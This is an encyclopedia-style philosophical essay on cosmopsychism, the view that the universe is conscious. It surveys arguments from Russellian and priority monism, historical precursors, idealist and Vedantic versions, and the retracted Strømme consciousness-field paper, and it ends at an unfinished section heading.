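# Cosmopsychism: The View That the Universe Is a Conscious Mind with a Purpose

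## What it means to say that the universe is conscious

Cosmopsychism is the view that the universe as a whole is conscious. Most philosophers who defend it add that human and animal minds depend on the universe's mind. It belongs to panpsychism, a family of views which hold that consciousness is a basic and widespread feature of the physical world and existed long before the first brains. Plato and the Stoics already described the world as a living creature with a soul, but the word "cosmopsychism" dates from 2008, and nearly all the academic work under that name came later.

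People who call the universe conscious can mean different things. At the least, they mean that it has experience of some kind. Some also mean that it thinks, and acts in response to how things are. A few go further and hold that it has aims, and that intelligent life is one of them. The weaker claims don't entail the stronger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panpsychism* allows that the universe's consciousness might be a "gigantic mess", too incoherent to support any thinking. The philosopher Philip Goff, however, proposed in 2019 that the universe is an agent that responds to value, to explain why the laws of physics permit life. Other philosophers believe in cosmic purpose without holding that the universe is conscious.

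The claim that the universe is conscious does not settle anything about God. Pantheists hold that the universe is God, whereas a cosmopsychist can think the universe is conscious without thinking it is divine. Panentheists hold that the universe exists within God, who is also more than the universe. Traditional theists hold that God made the universe and is distinct from it, so the mind responsible for the universe is not the universe's own. Marshall (2025) observes in *What is it like to be the universe?* that whether a conscious universe would deserve worship depends a good deal on what its consciousness is like.

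### What kind of experience

Consciousness here means phenomenal consciousness, which is experience as it feels from within. A thing is conscious if there is something it is like to be that thing, a phrase that the philosopher Thomas Nagel made famous in 1974 by asking what it is like to be a bat. The pain of a toothache and the taste of coffee are examples of experiences. A subject is a thing that has experiences. These definitions do not require intelligence, memory or a sense of self, and most people would agree that a mouse is a subject.

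Thought requires more than experience does. A thought is usually understood as an attitude to a proposition, such as believing that Budapest is the capital of Hungary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that today's panpsychists attribute experience, but not thought, to the basic constituents of matter. Saying that they believe electrons have hopes and dreams caricatures their view. A cosmopsychist can likewise attribute experience to the universe without attributing thought to it.

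It is hard even to guess what the universe's experience might be like. Bats have eyes not too different from ours, so they presumably see something, but the universe has no sense organs or brain that anyone knows of. Some scientists have compared the web of galaxies to a network of neurons, but Marshall points out that the likeness is only in how the matter is spread out, and no one seriously suggests that galaxies work as neurons do. He does argue that if our experience depends on the universe's experience, the two cannot be wholly unlike, because the step from cosmic to human experience would then be as baffling as the step from matter to mind. The universe's experience should therefore contain at least some familiar qualities, perhaps colour. That seems right, but it establishes little, and it has no bearing on whether the universe thinks or wants anything.

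### The trouble with physicalism and dualism

The modern case for a conscious universe starts from dissatisfaction with the two standard accounts of how human experience fits into the world. Physicalists hold that the facts described by physical science account for everything, including consciousness. Dualists hold that conscious states are non-physical, whether they are properties of the brain or states of a separate soul.

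Critics of physicalism object that it leaves an explanatory gap. Suppose neuroscientists recorded everything that happens in the body of a person who stubs a toe. They could work out from the record why the person yelps and hops, but it is much harder to see how they could work out that it hurts. Goff, in *How Exactly Does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, attributes the difficulty to the concepts involved. The concepts of physical science are quantitative and available to any observer, while our concepts of experience are qualitative and come from having the experience ourselves. If he is right, more data of the same kind would not help.

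Many philosophers make the complaint more precise by appealing to zombies, creatures physically identical to human beings that scream and run from a knife but feel nothing. If zombies are even possible, the physical facts do not guarantee the facts of experience, and physicalism is false. Physicalists most often reply that zombies are imaginable but impossible. They argue that we have two very different ways of thinking about the same brain state, and that we mistake the difference between them for a difference in what we are thinking about.

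Dualists don't claim that experience can be derived from matter, so they don't have to explain how it could be. But they do have to explain how experience can affect the physical world. Many philosophers believe that the physical world is causally closed, meaning that every physical event has a sufficient physical cause. If so, the impulses in your nerves are enough to pull your hand off the stove, without any contribution from a non-physical pain. The dualist must then say either that pain never causes anything or that each such movement has two complete causes, and most people find both answers hard to believe. This is called the causal exclusion problem. How serious it is depends on the evidence for closure, and Goff remarks that philosophers often state the principle but rarely defend it. One inductive defence is that researchers who trace causes through the brain have never found an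 event that needed a non-physical cause.

Panpsychists offer a third way. They explain human experience by more basic experience, so they need not derive it from matter that has none, and they place that basic experience inside the physical world, where it can have effects. The British philosopher Galen Strawson has argued that no other view will work. Water molecules are not liquid, but once we know how they slide past one another, we can see why many of them together make a liquid. Strawson holds that no comparable explanation could take us from things with no experience to a thing that has some, so experience must have been present from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the possibility that a "Darwin of consciousness" will yet find such an explanation, or that there is one which human minds cannot grasp. Strawson's argument is therefore a good reason to look for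 alternatives to deriving experience from matter without it, but it does not prove panpsychism.

### Russellian monism

Most current panpsychists develop the third way using an idea that philosophers now call Russellian monism. Bertrand Russell published it in *The Analysis of Matter* in 1927, and the physicist Arthur Eddington arrived at it independently the same year.

Physicists describe matter by what it does. Things with mass attract one another and resist acceleration, and things with charge attract or repel one another. Physicists don't need to know what matter is apart from what it does, because their predictions would be the same whatever the answer. Suppose, though, that an electron has some inner nature as well as its behaviour. We seem to glimpse such a nature in our own experience. If dualism is false, your experience is part of what your brain is in itself, while a neuroscientist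 looking at a scan describes what the same brain does. Panpsychist Russellian monists extend this idea to matter in general and hold that mass and charge are, in their own nature, forms of experience.

If that is right, both of the earlier difficulties ease. Pain is what certain nervous activity is in itself, so when the activity pulls the hand away, the pain does too, and they are not two separate causes. We also don't have to explain how feeling arises from mere quantities, because the quantities only describe how something with feeling behaves.

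Some philosophers object that there is no inner nature to find. On their view, an electron is just a bundle of dispositions to repel some things and attract others. The standard reply is that this leads to a regress. We understand flammability because we know what burning is. But if burning is only a disposition to bring about something else, and that something else is another disposition, we never learn what is being brought about. Russell joked that things would all be "each other's washing". Goff does not rest his case on the regress. He says that even if a world of pure dispositions makes sense, the Russellian one may too, and that we should choose between them by which explains more.

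The step from brains to all other matter is more doubtful. Eddington thought it rather silly to admit complete ignorance of matter's inner nature, assume that this nature is unlike mind, and then wonder where mind comes from. Goff similarly argues that if the only matter we know from within involves experience, the simplest guess is that the rest does too. But brains are a tiny and very unusual portion of all matter. A Russellian monist can equally well suppose that the hidden nature of matter is not itself experience but yields experience in the right arrangement, a view called panprotopsychism, which has able defenders. So the argument allows for experience in the physical world without establishing how widespread it is. It also doesn't establish whether the inner nature in question belongs to particles or to the universe taken as one thing.

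### Small minds first, or the large one

The choice between particles and the universe is a choice about grounding. One fact grounds another when the second holds because of the first and is nothing over and above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a party at Bill's house, where Bill and his friends dance and drink. The party consists in their dancing and drinking and is not a further thing that these activities cause.

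Cosmopsychists usually hold that the universe's experience is basic and that yours is grounded in it. They draw on priority monism, the doctrine that the universe is the one basic thing and its parts exist because it does. Philosophers tend to assume the opposite, that large things are grounded in small ones, so that a table is as it is because its particles are as they are. A panpsychist who shares this assumption is a micropsychist, who holds that the basic subjects are the smallest things and that your mind consists in the experiences of the particles in your brain and the way they are arranged. The definition of cosmopsychism does not strictly require that our experience be grounded in the universe's. One could hold that the universe is conscious and that its consciousness depends on its parts, or that the universe causes human minds which then exist in their own right. But philosophers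 who defend cosmopsychism at length normally defend the version in which our experience is grounded in the universe's.

The main reason for starting with one universal mind instead of many small ones is the combination problem, the difficulty of explaining how small minds could make up a larger one. If one person tastes salt while another hears a bell, there seems to be no third person who experiences both, however close together the two sit. William James, the American psychologist and philosopher, made this point in 1890 using the example of a hundred feelings. However tightly they are packed together, he wrote, each remains "shut in its own skin". If a feeling belonging to the whole group did appear, he argued, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, a completely new fact that no one could have deduced from the hundred.

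In *The Principles of Psychology*, James agrees that a believer in evolution has a motive for scattering "mind-dust" among the atoms, since otherwise consciousness appears from nowhere, but he denies that these bits of mind could ever combine. Herbert Spencer thought he had found a case in which they do. A listener hears taps one by one as long as they come no faster than about sixteen a second, but hears faster taps as a single continuous tone. Spencer inferred that many little feelings had fused into one. James answered that the fusing could just as well take place in the nerves, before there is any feeling, so that the tone is one feeling with one large underlying brain process. He also asked why, if bits of feeling combine by themselves, a cut that touches only the nerves should break up a person's consciousness.

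More recent versions of the problem are more precise. Sam Coleman argues that a point of view is defined partly by the experiences it excludes. Each of us has only our own experiences, so a mind that combined your point of view with mine would have to have only your experiences and also only mine. Goff uses a variant of the zombie, a body physically identical to a human one in which every particle feels something but nothing larger than a particle does. If such a thing is possible, conscious particles are not enough to make a conscious person. This is awkward for panpsychists, many of whom gave up physicalism because of zombies.

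A micropsychist can avoid the problem by appealing to strong emergence, the proposal that an extra law of nature brings a new subject into being whenever conscious particles come together in the right pattern. The earlier worry about causation then returns, because if the particles already account for everything the body does, the new subject has nothing left to cause. One may also wonder why we should posit conscious particles, since a dualist could have the extra law without them. Goff thinks panpsychism still has an advantage, because all its basic properties are of one kind and dualism needs two.

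Cosmopsychists start with a single conscious subject, the universe, so they don't need to explain how smaller subjects combine into a larger one. They must instead explain how that single subject gives rise to billions of limited ones, none of which seems to have any awareness of the others' experiences. Philosophers disagree about whether this decombination problem is any easier to solve than the problem of combination.

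### From the world soul to a blog post

The earliest detailed account of a universe with a mind is in Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue on the origin of the cosmos. The speaker, Timaeus, tells how a divine Craftsman brought order to a disorderly world. The Craftsman reasoned that a thing with intelligence is finer than a thing without it, and that nothing can have intelligence without a soul, so he put intelligence in soul and soul in body, and the world became a living creature. Marshall reads Plato as inferring the soul's intelligence from the harmonious movements of the stars and planets, and Betegh describes those movements as the visible side of the soul's regular motions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Timaeus* (2005), the Craftsman mixes the soul from Sameness, Difference and Being in musical proportions and divides it into two intersecting circles, which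 account both for what the soul can know and for how the heavens are laid out.

Plato had no word for consciousness in the modern sense. He describes the world soul as a thinking thing that moves the heavens, which is a stronger claim than saying that the universe has experiences. On a literal reading of his creation story, the purpose belongs to the Craftsman, who is outside the world he makes. But many of Plato's followers took the story as a metaphor, and some readers suspect that the Craftsman is only a way of talking about the world soul. If so, the purpose belongs to the universe itself.

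Zeno of Citium, who founded the Stoic school, argued that the world must be alive and intelligent because it bears living and intelligent creatures. If olive trees bore flutes that played in tune, he reasoned, you would conclude that the olive knew something about flute-playing, and if plane trees bore harps, you would conclude that they knew music too. *Zeno of Citium on Flute-Playing Olives and Harp-Bearing Trees* (Gray, 2013) reproduces the passage in which Cicero reports this argument.

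The principle behind Zeno's argument, that nothing can give rise to what it lacks, is false as it stands. Molecules that are not liquid make up liquids, and the principle would also imply that the universe can play the flute, since it has produced flautists. Strawson's argument looks like a repaired version of Zeno's. He keeps the principle only for the step from no experience to some, where nobody has an explanation like the one for liquids. His conclusion is weaker, though, because it places experience only somewhere at the bottom of things, while Zeno's argument, had it worked, would have shown that the world is intelligent.

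The Stoics also had no equivalent of Plato's separate Craftsman. They held that god, the soul of the world and the world were the same. Marshall counts most cosmopsychists today as Stoic rather than Platonic in that they place no mind beyond the universe.

In April 1676, anticipating James by two centuries, Leibniz argued that a soul cannot be "an entity by aggregation" and that the universe, being such an entity, has no soul. This is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to form a cosmic mind by combining smaller ones. It does not apply to Plato, whose world soul is not a compound of smaller souls, or to cosmopsychists who deny that the universe is an aggregate. Leibniz himself could not maintain the objection, as Costantini (2024) explains in *There is No Anima Mundi*, because he came to believe that every living thing has a soul although its body is an aggregate.

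Leibniz's later argument was mathematical. A whole must be greater than any of its parts, but infinite collections break this rule. The square numbers, for example, are only some of the whole numbers, yet every whole number can be paired with its own square. He concluded that an infinite collection is not really a whole. Since the world is infinite, it is not a whole either, and only a whole can have a soul. Costantini notes that the argument depends entirely on rejecting infinite number, and because mathematicians have worked comfortably with infinite numbers since Georg Cantor, it persuades few people now.

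In the nineteenth century, Gustav Fechner in Germany and Josiah Royce in the United States defended views very close to modern cosmopsychism. Both took a world-soul or world-mind to be the foundation of reality and everything else to be part of it, and neither attributed minds to the smallest bits of matter. Interest then collapsed, and from the 1930s most English-speaking philosophers were physicalists or distrusted metaphysics altogether. Timothy Sprigge, who defended an idealist form of panpsychism in 1983, was a rare exception.

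Justin Gaudry proposed the word "cosmopsychism", "for want of a better term", in *Does Physicalism entail Cosmopsychism?* (2008), posted on his blog Panexperientialism on 24 May. He credited the idea of a cosmic subject to the philosopher Freya Mathews and took his argument from Strawson. Strawson assumes that everything physical consists of ultimate small constituents. Gaudry did not assume this about experience, so he considered whether basic experience might be in the small constituents, in the universe as a whole, or in something in between, such as a brain. He ruled out brains because other basic properties are common and occur in simple things, so it would be arbitrary for one to occur only in rare and complicated organs. He leaned towards the universe over the small constituents, partly because fields and waves are continuous and seem a poor match for many separate little subjects.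 He admitted that this fell far short of a proof. The argument's weakest point is probably its dismissal of brains, since they are the only place where everyone agrees experience occurs.

In his post, Gaudry also identified the main difficulty, which is to explain how parts of the cosmic subject branch off and become subjects themselves. He called this the differentiation problem. Academic philosophers soon took up the view. Jonathan Schaffer's 2010 defence of priority monism gave them a respectable way to treat the universe as more basic than its parts. Mathews published a detailed version of the view in 2011, followed by Ludwig Jaskolla and Alexander Buck in 2012, Itay Shani in 2015, Yujin Nagasawa and Khai Wager in 2016, and Goff in 2017. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them were drawn to the view because they thought it could deal with the combination problem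 better than micropsychism could.

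## The universe as the one basic conscious thing

Some cosmopsychists believe that the universe has experience but no thoughts or aims. The usual argument for this view joins Russellian monism to priority monism:

1. Matter has an inner nature as well as the behaviour that physicists describe.
2. The simplest hypothesis about the inner nature of the most basic matter is that it consists of experience.
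3. The most basic physical thing is the universe as a whole.
4. So the universe as a whole probably has experience.

Wager (2020), in *Panpsychism and Cosmopsychism*, defends a version with much the same components. The premises are independent. A micropsychist accepts that the basic inner nature is experience but denies that the universe is the basic thing. One could also accept that the universe is the basic thing but deny that its inner nature is experience. Goff (2018), in *Did the universe design itself?*, lists that combination as a possible view, though he knows of nobody who holds it.

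The appeal to simplicity starts from brains, and a brain is no more like a universe than it is like an electron, so the appeal doesn't favor cosmopsychism over micropsychism. Cosmopsychists rely mostly on Jonathan Schaffer for the claim that the universe is more basic than its parts.

### Wholes before parts

Schaffer, a monist, argues in *Monism* (2010) that he and his pluralist opponents can agree on everything that exists, including all the planets, pebbles and people. They disagree about which of these things exist because of which others. Bertrand Russell had dismissed monists for thinking that only one thing exists, when anyone can see that there are many, and Schaffer replies that this was a misreading.

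A heap of sand exists because its grains do, but a circle seems more basic than its semicircles, which you get only by drawing a line across it. Schaffer thinks that common sense treats the universe like the circle, as a whole that is more basic than its parts. He gives this little weight, rightly, since most people have never considered the question.

Schaffer's main arguments use a test of completeness. If you copied all the basic things and the basic relations between them exactly, you would have copied everything. The atoms of Democritus would pass this test if every fact about the world came down to what each atom is like and where it is. Schaffer argues that quantum mechanics rules this out.

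### Two electrons with one state

Electrons have a property called spin. Measuring it along any direction gives one of two results, up or down. Physicists can prepare two electrons in what they call the singlet state:

(|↑⟩₁|↓⟩₂ − |↓⟩₁|↑⟩₂) / √2

The first term stands for electron 1 being up and electron 2 down, and the second for the reverse. Squaring each term's number, 1/√2, gives its probability, so each outcome has a chance of one half. There is no term for both up or both down, so the two results are always opposite, however far apart the electrons are. But in such a pair, which physicists call entangled, neither electron has a definite spin state of its own, and the formula cannot be rewritten as a state of electron 1 multiplied by a state of electron 2.

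Changing the minus sign to a plus leaves each electron, taken alone, exactly as it was, with even chances of up and down in every direction. But if you measure both electrons along the same horizontal direction instead of the vertical one, a pair with the minus sign still gives opposite results, while a pair with the plus sign always gives matching ones. So the states of the individual electrons don't determine the state of the pair, although anyone who knows the state of the pair can calculate the state of each electron.

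Schaffer concludes that an entangled system is a basic unit, and he argues that the universe is such a system. Everything interacted in the Big Bang, and interactions entangle things. Schrödinger's equation, the law by which quantum states change over time, almost never undoes that entanglement. A second, mathematical argument is that if the universe has a quantum state, that state is almost certain to be entangled, because unentangled states are a vanishingly small share of the possible ones. Only the whole universe would then pass the test of completeness.

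### Priority or only connection

A pluralist can accept all of this physics and reject the conclusion. If two stones lie five metres apart, neither stone by itself settles the distance between them, but nobody infers that the pair is more basic than the stones. We just say that the stones stand in a relation. The pluralist can likewise treat entanglement as another basic relation between particles, alongside distance. Schaffer calls this the pluralist's best reply in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on monism.

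He still thinks it has drawbacks. Distances hold between two things at a time, but three particles can be entangled in a way that no set of relations between pairs captures. The pluralist then needs one basic relation for three particles, another for four, and so on. Physicists also treat the total spin of a silver atom just as they treat the spin of a single electron, and this uniformity is lost if the atom's spin is really a relation among its parts. The philosopher Claudio Calosi has shown that two-place relations are enough if one particle can be entangled with the group formed by the others. But then a basic relation involves a group, which the pluralist does not regard as basic.

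These problems make pluralism less elegant, but not contradictory. Entanglement shows that things are more deeply connected than Democritus supposed. One can conclude from this that the whole is more basic than its parts only if one prefers a single basic whole to many unfamiliar relations. Some philosophers choose neither and say that entangled particles depend on each other and on nothing more basic.

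Calosi (2017) points out in *Quantum monism* that the argument also depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. In relational interpretations, a system has a quantum state only relative to another system, and nothing exists outside the universe for its state to be relative to. In collapse theories, quantum states sometimes collapse into more definite ones, which breaks entanglements, though Calosi suspects that enough entanglement would remain for Schaffer's purposes. In some modal interpretations, the parts of the universe have definite properties that the quantum state of the whole leaves open, which would make the parts basic.

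Calosi also reports a more radical objection from the philosopher of physics John Earman. Whether a state counts as entangled depends on which measurable quantities we assign to the parts. In quantum field theory, the quantities measurable in a large region can all be generated from those of the smaller regions that make it up, no matter how entangled the state is. By that standard, the whole is no more than the sum of its parts. Schaffer's argument is strongest for someone who believes that the quantum state is real, that the universe has one, and that it never collapses. Physicists disagree about all three claims.

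### Matter without smallest parts

Schaffer has another argument that does not depend on quantum mechanics. Philosophers call matter "gunk" if every piece of it has smaller pieces, without end. Schaffer argues that gunk is possible, because we can conceive of it, the standard logic of parts and wholes allows it, and some physicists take it seriously. He adds that if parts are prior to wholes, or wholes to parts, this must be so in every possible world. A gunky world has no smallest parts, so they cannot be basic there. Every world has a whole, however, so the whole must be basic in every world, including ours.

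A pluralist could say that in gunk, where everything has further parts, things get more and more basic forever and nothing is at the bottom. Einar Bohn replies with the reverse case, suggesting that perhaps there could be "junk", a world in which everything is part of something larger, so there is no largest whole. Schaffer answers that the standard logic of parts and wholes allows gunk but not junk. That is true, but the standard logic assumes that any things whatever make up a whole, which someone who believes in junk denies. Baron and Tallant (2016), in *Monism*, argue against Schaffer using "island universes", regions of spacetime with no connection to one another.

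Schaffer also argues from the mere possibility of a universe with properties that its parts do not fix. The parts could never have properties that the whole does not fix, he says, because having parts of a certain kind is itself a property of the whole, so any exact copy of the whole includes copies of the parts. This is correct, but it does not show that the whole is more basic than its parts. An exact copy of a heap of sand also includes copies of the grains, yet the heap exists because of the grains.

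### Particles as ripples in fields

In quantum field theory, an electron is an excitation of a field that extends through all of space, roughly as a wave is a disturbance of the sea. The number of particles need not be definite, and it can even depend on how an observer moves. In the predicted Unruh effect, an accelerating observer would detect many particles where a steadily moving one would detect only empty space. Schaffer doubts that the world is ultimately made of things whose number can be indefinite or vary with the observer. If he is right, that is a problem for pluralists, who need fundamental particles for the entanglement relations to hold between.

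This is a good reason to doubt that particles are basic, which is a problem for micropsychists who place the basic experiences in them. It is a weaker reason to think that there is only one basic thing. The theory has several fields, each with values in different places, so a pluralist can treat fields or regions as basic instead of particles.

### Is the universe a thing or a heap?

E. J. Lowe objected in 2012 that Schaffer never explains what kind of object the cosmos is. Schaffer had written that cosmologists study it. Lowe replied that they study the large-scale structure of spacetime and how mass and energy are spread through it, and he doubted that "the cosmos" names an object. He argued that even if every collection of things adds up to a whole, that whole is a mere sum, which exists because of its parts and gets its identity from them. For example, a heap made of different rocks would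 be a different heap.

Tallant, in *Ontological Dependence in a Spacetime-World*, answers for Schaffer by identifying the cosmos with spacetime. Schaffer had argued elsewhere that material objects are regions of spacetime, so a stone is the same thing as the place it fills. Physicists study spacetime, which curves in the presence of matter. Spacetime also seems to be more than a heap of parts. A flat sheet and an endless cylinder are the same in every small patch, so you cannot tell from a single patch which surface it belongs to. The surfaces still differ as wholes, because any loop drawn on the sheet can shrink to a point but a loop around the cylinder cannot. Tallant adds that regions owe their identity to their position in the whole, as Newton thought that yesterday would no longer be yesterday if it changed places with today.

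The reply is more persuasive about spacetime than about stones, because it covers stones only if they are nothing but regions of spacetime.

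## Consciousness as all there is, and the appeal to mystical experience

Cosmopsychists who follow Russell and Schaffer hold that the universe has experience, whereas idealists hold that the universe is experience and that nothing exists apart from it. For idealists, a stone is how part of a larger experience appears to us, rather than a material object with a faint inner life of its own. Idealists have also said more than most cosmopsychists about what the cosmic mind is like, and their accounts differ enough to affect whether such a mind could have a purpose.

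### An experience that contains every other

Marshall quotes Timothy Sprigge's description of the universe as a "single absolute all-embracing experience or consciousness", which includes everything anyone ever feels. We live through one moment after another, always pushing on to the next, but Sprigge's Absolute has all of its moments together. That fits a common reading of special relativity, in which past, present and future events all exist in one spacetime. Sprigge thought that because the Absolute is an eternal whole, it has none of our "restless urges" and is content, even joyful. He called it divine and thought it a proper object of religion, though he did not take it to be God as most people understand God.

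Sprigge's claim that the Absolute is content is hard to accept, because the Absolute contains every toothache and bereavement exactly as somebody feels it. A harsh chord can improve a piece of music because it doesn't hurt anyone, whereas Sprigge needs each pain to stay fully painful while belonging to an experience that is happy overall. The Absolute's being eternal doesn't obviously make that possible.

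### Matter as thought seen from outside

In *The Universe in Consciousness*, Bernardo Kastrup (2018) explains in more detail how a world of pure consciousness could look like a world of matter. He holds that only a cosmic consciousness exists and that experiences are its movements, as a dance is the movement of a dancer. Physicists treat an electron as an excitation of a field. Kastrup keeps their equations and proposes that the field is consciousness.

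He holds that living creatures are parts of this consciousness that have split off from the rest, much as personalities do in a dissociative disorder. Before the first organism formed, there were thoughts but no perceptions. The thoughts around an organism press on its boundary, and perception is how that pressure feels from inside. The physical world is therefore how the universe's thoughts look to a creature outside them. Your brain is how your inner life looks to somebody else, which is why brain activity and experience match so closely. We all see the same world because the same thoughts surround us all, and we can't change it by wishing because our wishes have split off from those thoughts too.

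If the physical world consists of the universe's thoughts, Kastrup must explain why rocks do not look much like thoughts. He borrows an answer from the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, who compares perception to a computer desktop. A blue rectangle on the screen stands for a file, but the file is a pattern of microscopic switches and is neither blue nor rectangular. We evolved to perceive whatever helps us survive, and an accurate view of the universe's thoughts might not help. Kastrup also cites a mathematical result from Karl Friston and two colleagues, which he takes to imply that an organism whose inner states mirrored the world perfectly would lose its internal order, so organisms must represent their surroundings in a compressed code.

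He uses another analogy against micropsychists. The image of a person on a television screen consists of pixels, but the person does not. We know about particles only through perception, even when we detect them with instruments. So particles may be the pixels of what we perceive, and it doesn't follow that the perceiver consists of tiny parts.

Kastrup's main argument for idealism is that it requires the fewest assumptions. Some cosmopsychists give the universe a physical side as well as an experiential one. If the experiential side can account for everything we observe, he argues, we should do without the physical side.

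Idealism's advantage in simplicity is smaller than it looks. Physicalists also believe in only one kind of thing, so Kastrup has an advantage over them only if they cannot explain experience. Russellian cosmopsychists say that mass and charge are what experience does, so they don't believe in a second kind of thing either. Idealism also needs its own assumptions. Kastrup models the cosmic mind on the human mind, where a feeling evokes an idea and the idea evokes a memory. But human thoughts wander, while the thoughts that look to us like falling stones would have to follow exact equations without exception. According to Marshall, Kastrup has since described the cosmic mind as instinctive and without self-awareness, much like the blind will that Arthur Schopenhauer believed underlies the world. This helps a little, because instincts are more regular than daydreams, but no animal's instincts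 are nearly as regular as gravity.

### Consciousness that belongs to no one

Kastrup's cosmic consciousness is still a subject, with a point of view and a stream of experiences. Miri Albahari, in *Beyond Cosmopsychism and the Great I Am*, gives up the cosmic subject. She draws on Advaita Vedanta, a Hindu school that owes its classic form to the eighth-century philosopher Shankara. "Advaita" means "not two", and the school's followers believe that everything rests on a consciousness that isn't divided into someone who is aware and the things they are aware of. They believe that this consciousness is already the background of all our experience, that the illusion of being a separate self hides it from us, and that meditation can remove the illusion permanently.

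Albahari thinks this goes beyond cosmopsychism. Cosmopsychists treat consciousness as a feature of the universe, perhaps its inner nature. In Advaita the universe, including space and time, depends on consciousness, so consciousness itself is not in space or time. Cosmopsychists also don't usually expect anyone to experience the cosmic mind directly, whereas Advaitins say people have done so. Albahari herself gives up the cosmic subject because it would have to share all our contradictory thoughts, which she considers incoherent. A universal consciousness without a subject avoids this problem because there is no one who has to hold all those thoughts.

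An experience that nobody has is hard to imagine, so Albahari divides the ordinary subject into bare awareness and the particular viewpoint from which it is aware of things. She then describes an imaginary deprivation tank in which your sight and hearing fade, then your sense of where your limbs are, and then your thoughts, memories and emotions. By the end you cannot tell where you stop and the world begins, or that time is passing. You might be unconscious, but Albahari finds it conceivable that awareness would remain as sharp as ever, without a viewpoint and without limits. She aims to show that the idea makes sense, and does not claim that this can really happen or that it would reveal the truth about the world if it did.

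Albahari also appeals to our experience of the present. Events come and go, but it always seems to be now, and this unmoving "now" seems to belong to whatever is observing the events. Yet we also believe there would still be a present moment if every living thing vanished. Albahari suggests that both thoughts could be right if the awareness in each of us were not confined to us. But the two thoughts may concern different things. The feeling that it is always now could simply be what being awake is like, and we can learn little from it about a present with nobody in it. Albahari says the argument is not conclusive.

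In her account, the ordinary world consists of many limited points of view, each with its own contents and each disposed to appear to the others in certain ways. She adapts this idea from the philosopher C. B. Martin, who held that salt dissolves in water only because each is disposed to interact with the other. A book looks one way to a cat and another way to someone who can read. On her view, when a group of philosophers leaves a conference room, the green table they were looking at does not continue to exist, and no God goes on perceiving it. If atoms have points of view, all that remains is the atoms appearing to one another.

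All these points of view come from the one consciousness somewhat as a dream comes from a dreamer, except that there is no dreamer. Albahari concedes that space, time and ordinary causation apply only inside the dream, so nobody can describe from outside how it arises. Her position is consistent, but this is a serious drawback in a theory of consciousness. Panpsychists complain that physicalists cannot explain how matter gives rise to experience, and Albahari can say little about how one undivided awareness gives rise to many divided ones.

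### Vivekananda and the marble floor

Shankara held that the world is ultimately unreal, but Swami Vivekananda (1863–1902), the Indian monk who introduced Vedanta to the West, thought it entirely real. In a chapter of Brüntrup, Göcke and Jaskolla's *Panentheism and Panpsychism* (2020), Ayon Maharaj reconstructs Vivekananda's position from his lectures and letters.

Vivekananda starts from Samkhya, an older Indian philosophy that divides reality into many conscious selves and an unconscious nature. Its followers consider even the mind part of nature, a very fine kind of matter that seems conscious because a self illuminates it. Vivekananda objects that if the selves are infinite, as Samkhya's followers believe, there can be only one, because several would limit one another. He also objects that a self completely separate from nature could have no relation to it. He concludes that self and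 nature are one, and that everything is a divine consciousness in different forms. This consciousness has an impersonal side, which is beyond description, and a personal side, which he identifies with God and the creative energy of the universe.

His guru, Sri Ramakrishna, also taught this, based on an experience in a temple of the goddess Kali. Ramakrishna said he saw the altar, the water vessels, the doorsill and the marble floor as consciousness, and saw the goddess in a wicked man outside. He fed a cat food meant for her because he saw that she had become the cat as well. Neither man thought the floor could feel anything. Vivekananda held that everything is made of consciousness, but that only a thing with a mind can reflect it, just as only a polished surface reflects light.

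Vivekananda argues for this mainly from evolution. He says an effect is only its cause in another form. Just as the tree was already in the seed, whatever comes out at the end of a process must have been there at the beginning. Evolution produced intelligent beings, and will in time produce perfect ones. The first living cell must therefore have contained the highest intelligence in a hidden form, and that intelligence is God. He supports this with the conservation of energy, since a machine never gives out more than somebody put into it.

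This repeats Zeno's argument from the flute-bearing olive trees and fails for the same reason. An acorn contains the instructions for an oak, not a miniature oak, and the tree grows mostly from air and water. Energy is conserved, but intelligence is not a quantity of energy, and no law of physics prevents it from increasing.

Maharaj thinks that Vivekananda also has a new account, which he calls grounding by manifestation, of how our experience depends on the divine one. One thing grounds another in this way if the second is a manifestation of the first. This definition names the relation but doesn't explain it. Any explanation has to come from Vivekananda's further claim that ignorance veils the divine consciousness to different degrees in different people.

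### An attempt to turn it into physics

In November 2025 Maria Strømme, a professor of materials science at Uppsala University, published an article in the journal *AIP Advances* describing consciousness as a field that underlies space, time and matter. Olle Lövgren (2026), in *Börja med människan, inte kosmos* ("Start with the human being, not the cosmos"), traces her basic principles of universal mind, universal consciousness and universal thought to the New Age mystic Sydney Banks. Strømme proposed that before the Big Bang there was only universal consciousness, in a quantum superposition with no definite properties. In her account, universal thought then made it collapse into definite states, and space, time and individual minds gradually appeared. She was extending a minority view in physics that quantum states collapse because conscious observers look at them.

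In Uppsala University's *Consciousness as the foundation* (2025), an interview about the article, Strømme said she was building on ideas that Einstein, Schrödinger, Heisenberg and Planck had explored. The interview also presented telepathy and near-death experiences as natural consequences of her model, in which each person's consciousness returns to the universal field at death.

Physicists at her university objected within weeks. Brenner and Zabzine (2025), in *Statement*, distanced the Department of Physics and Astronomy from the article and criticised the university's handling of the affair. The journal had retracted the article by 13 May 2026, and six days later the university withdrew the interview, as recorded in *(Unpublished article) Consciousness as the foundation* (Uppsala University, 2025). Anders Nilsson (2026) replied to Lövgren in the popular science magazine *Forskning & Framsteg*,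 arguing in *Strømmes teori om medvetandet är värd att ta på allvar* that Strømme's theory deserves serious attention.

Strømme predicted that people's mental activity could disturb quantum fluctuations, that two people meditating could affect each other's brain recordings, and that wars and natural disasters might produce measurable effects in the field. Lövgren replies that if failed experiments would refute the theory, it is in serious trouble, because no reputable journal has ever reported such effects, and that if they would not, there is little reason to treat it as science. He adds that the theory leaves nearly every ordinary question about consciousness unanswered, such as what consciousness does for an animal and whether we can perceive things unconsciously.

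None of this counts against Kastrup, who keeps the predictions of standard physics, or Albahari, who makes no predictions. But that also makes it hard to think of an experiment that would favour either of them over a physicalist who accepts the same equations.

Another of Lövgren's objections does apply to Albahari. The taste of Sichuan pepper may be impossible to describe, he says, but it is definite while you are tasting it. All the experience we know of is definite in this way, and he cannot understand what would be left of consciousness without that definiteness. Albahari could answer that bare awareness has a definite character too, a sense of being present. We could learn whether such an experience exists only from people who say they have had it.

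### Asking the mystics

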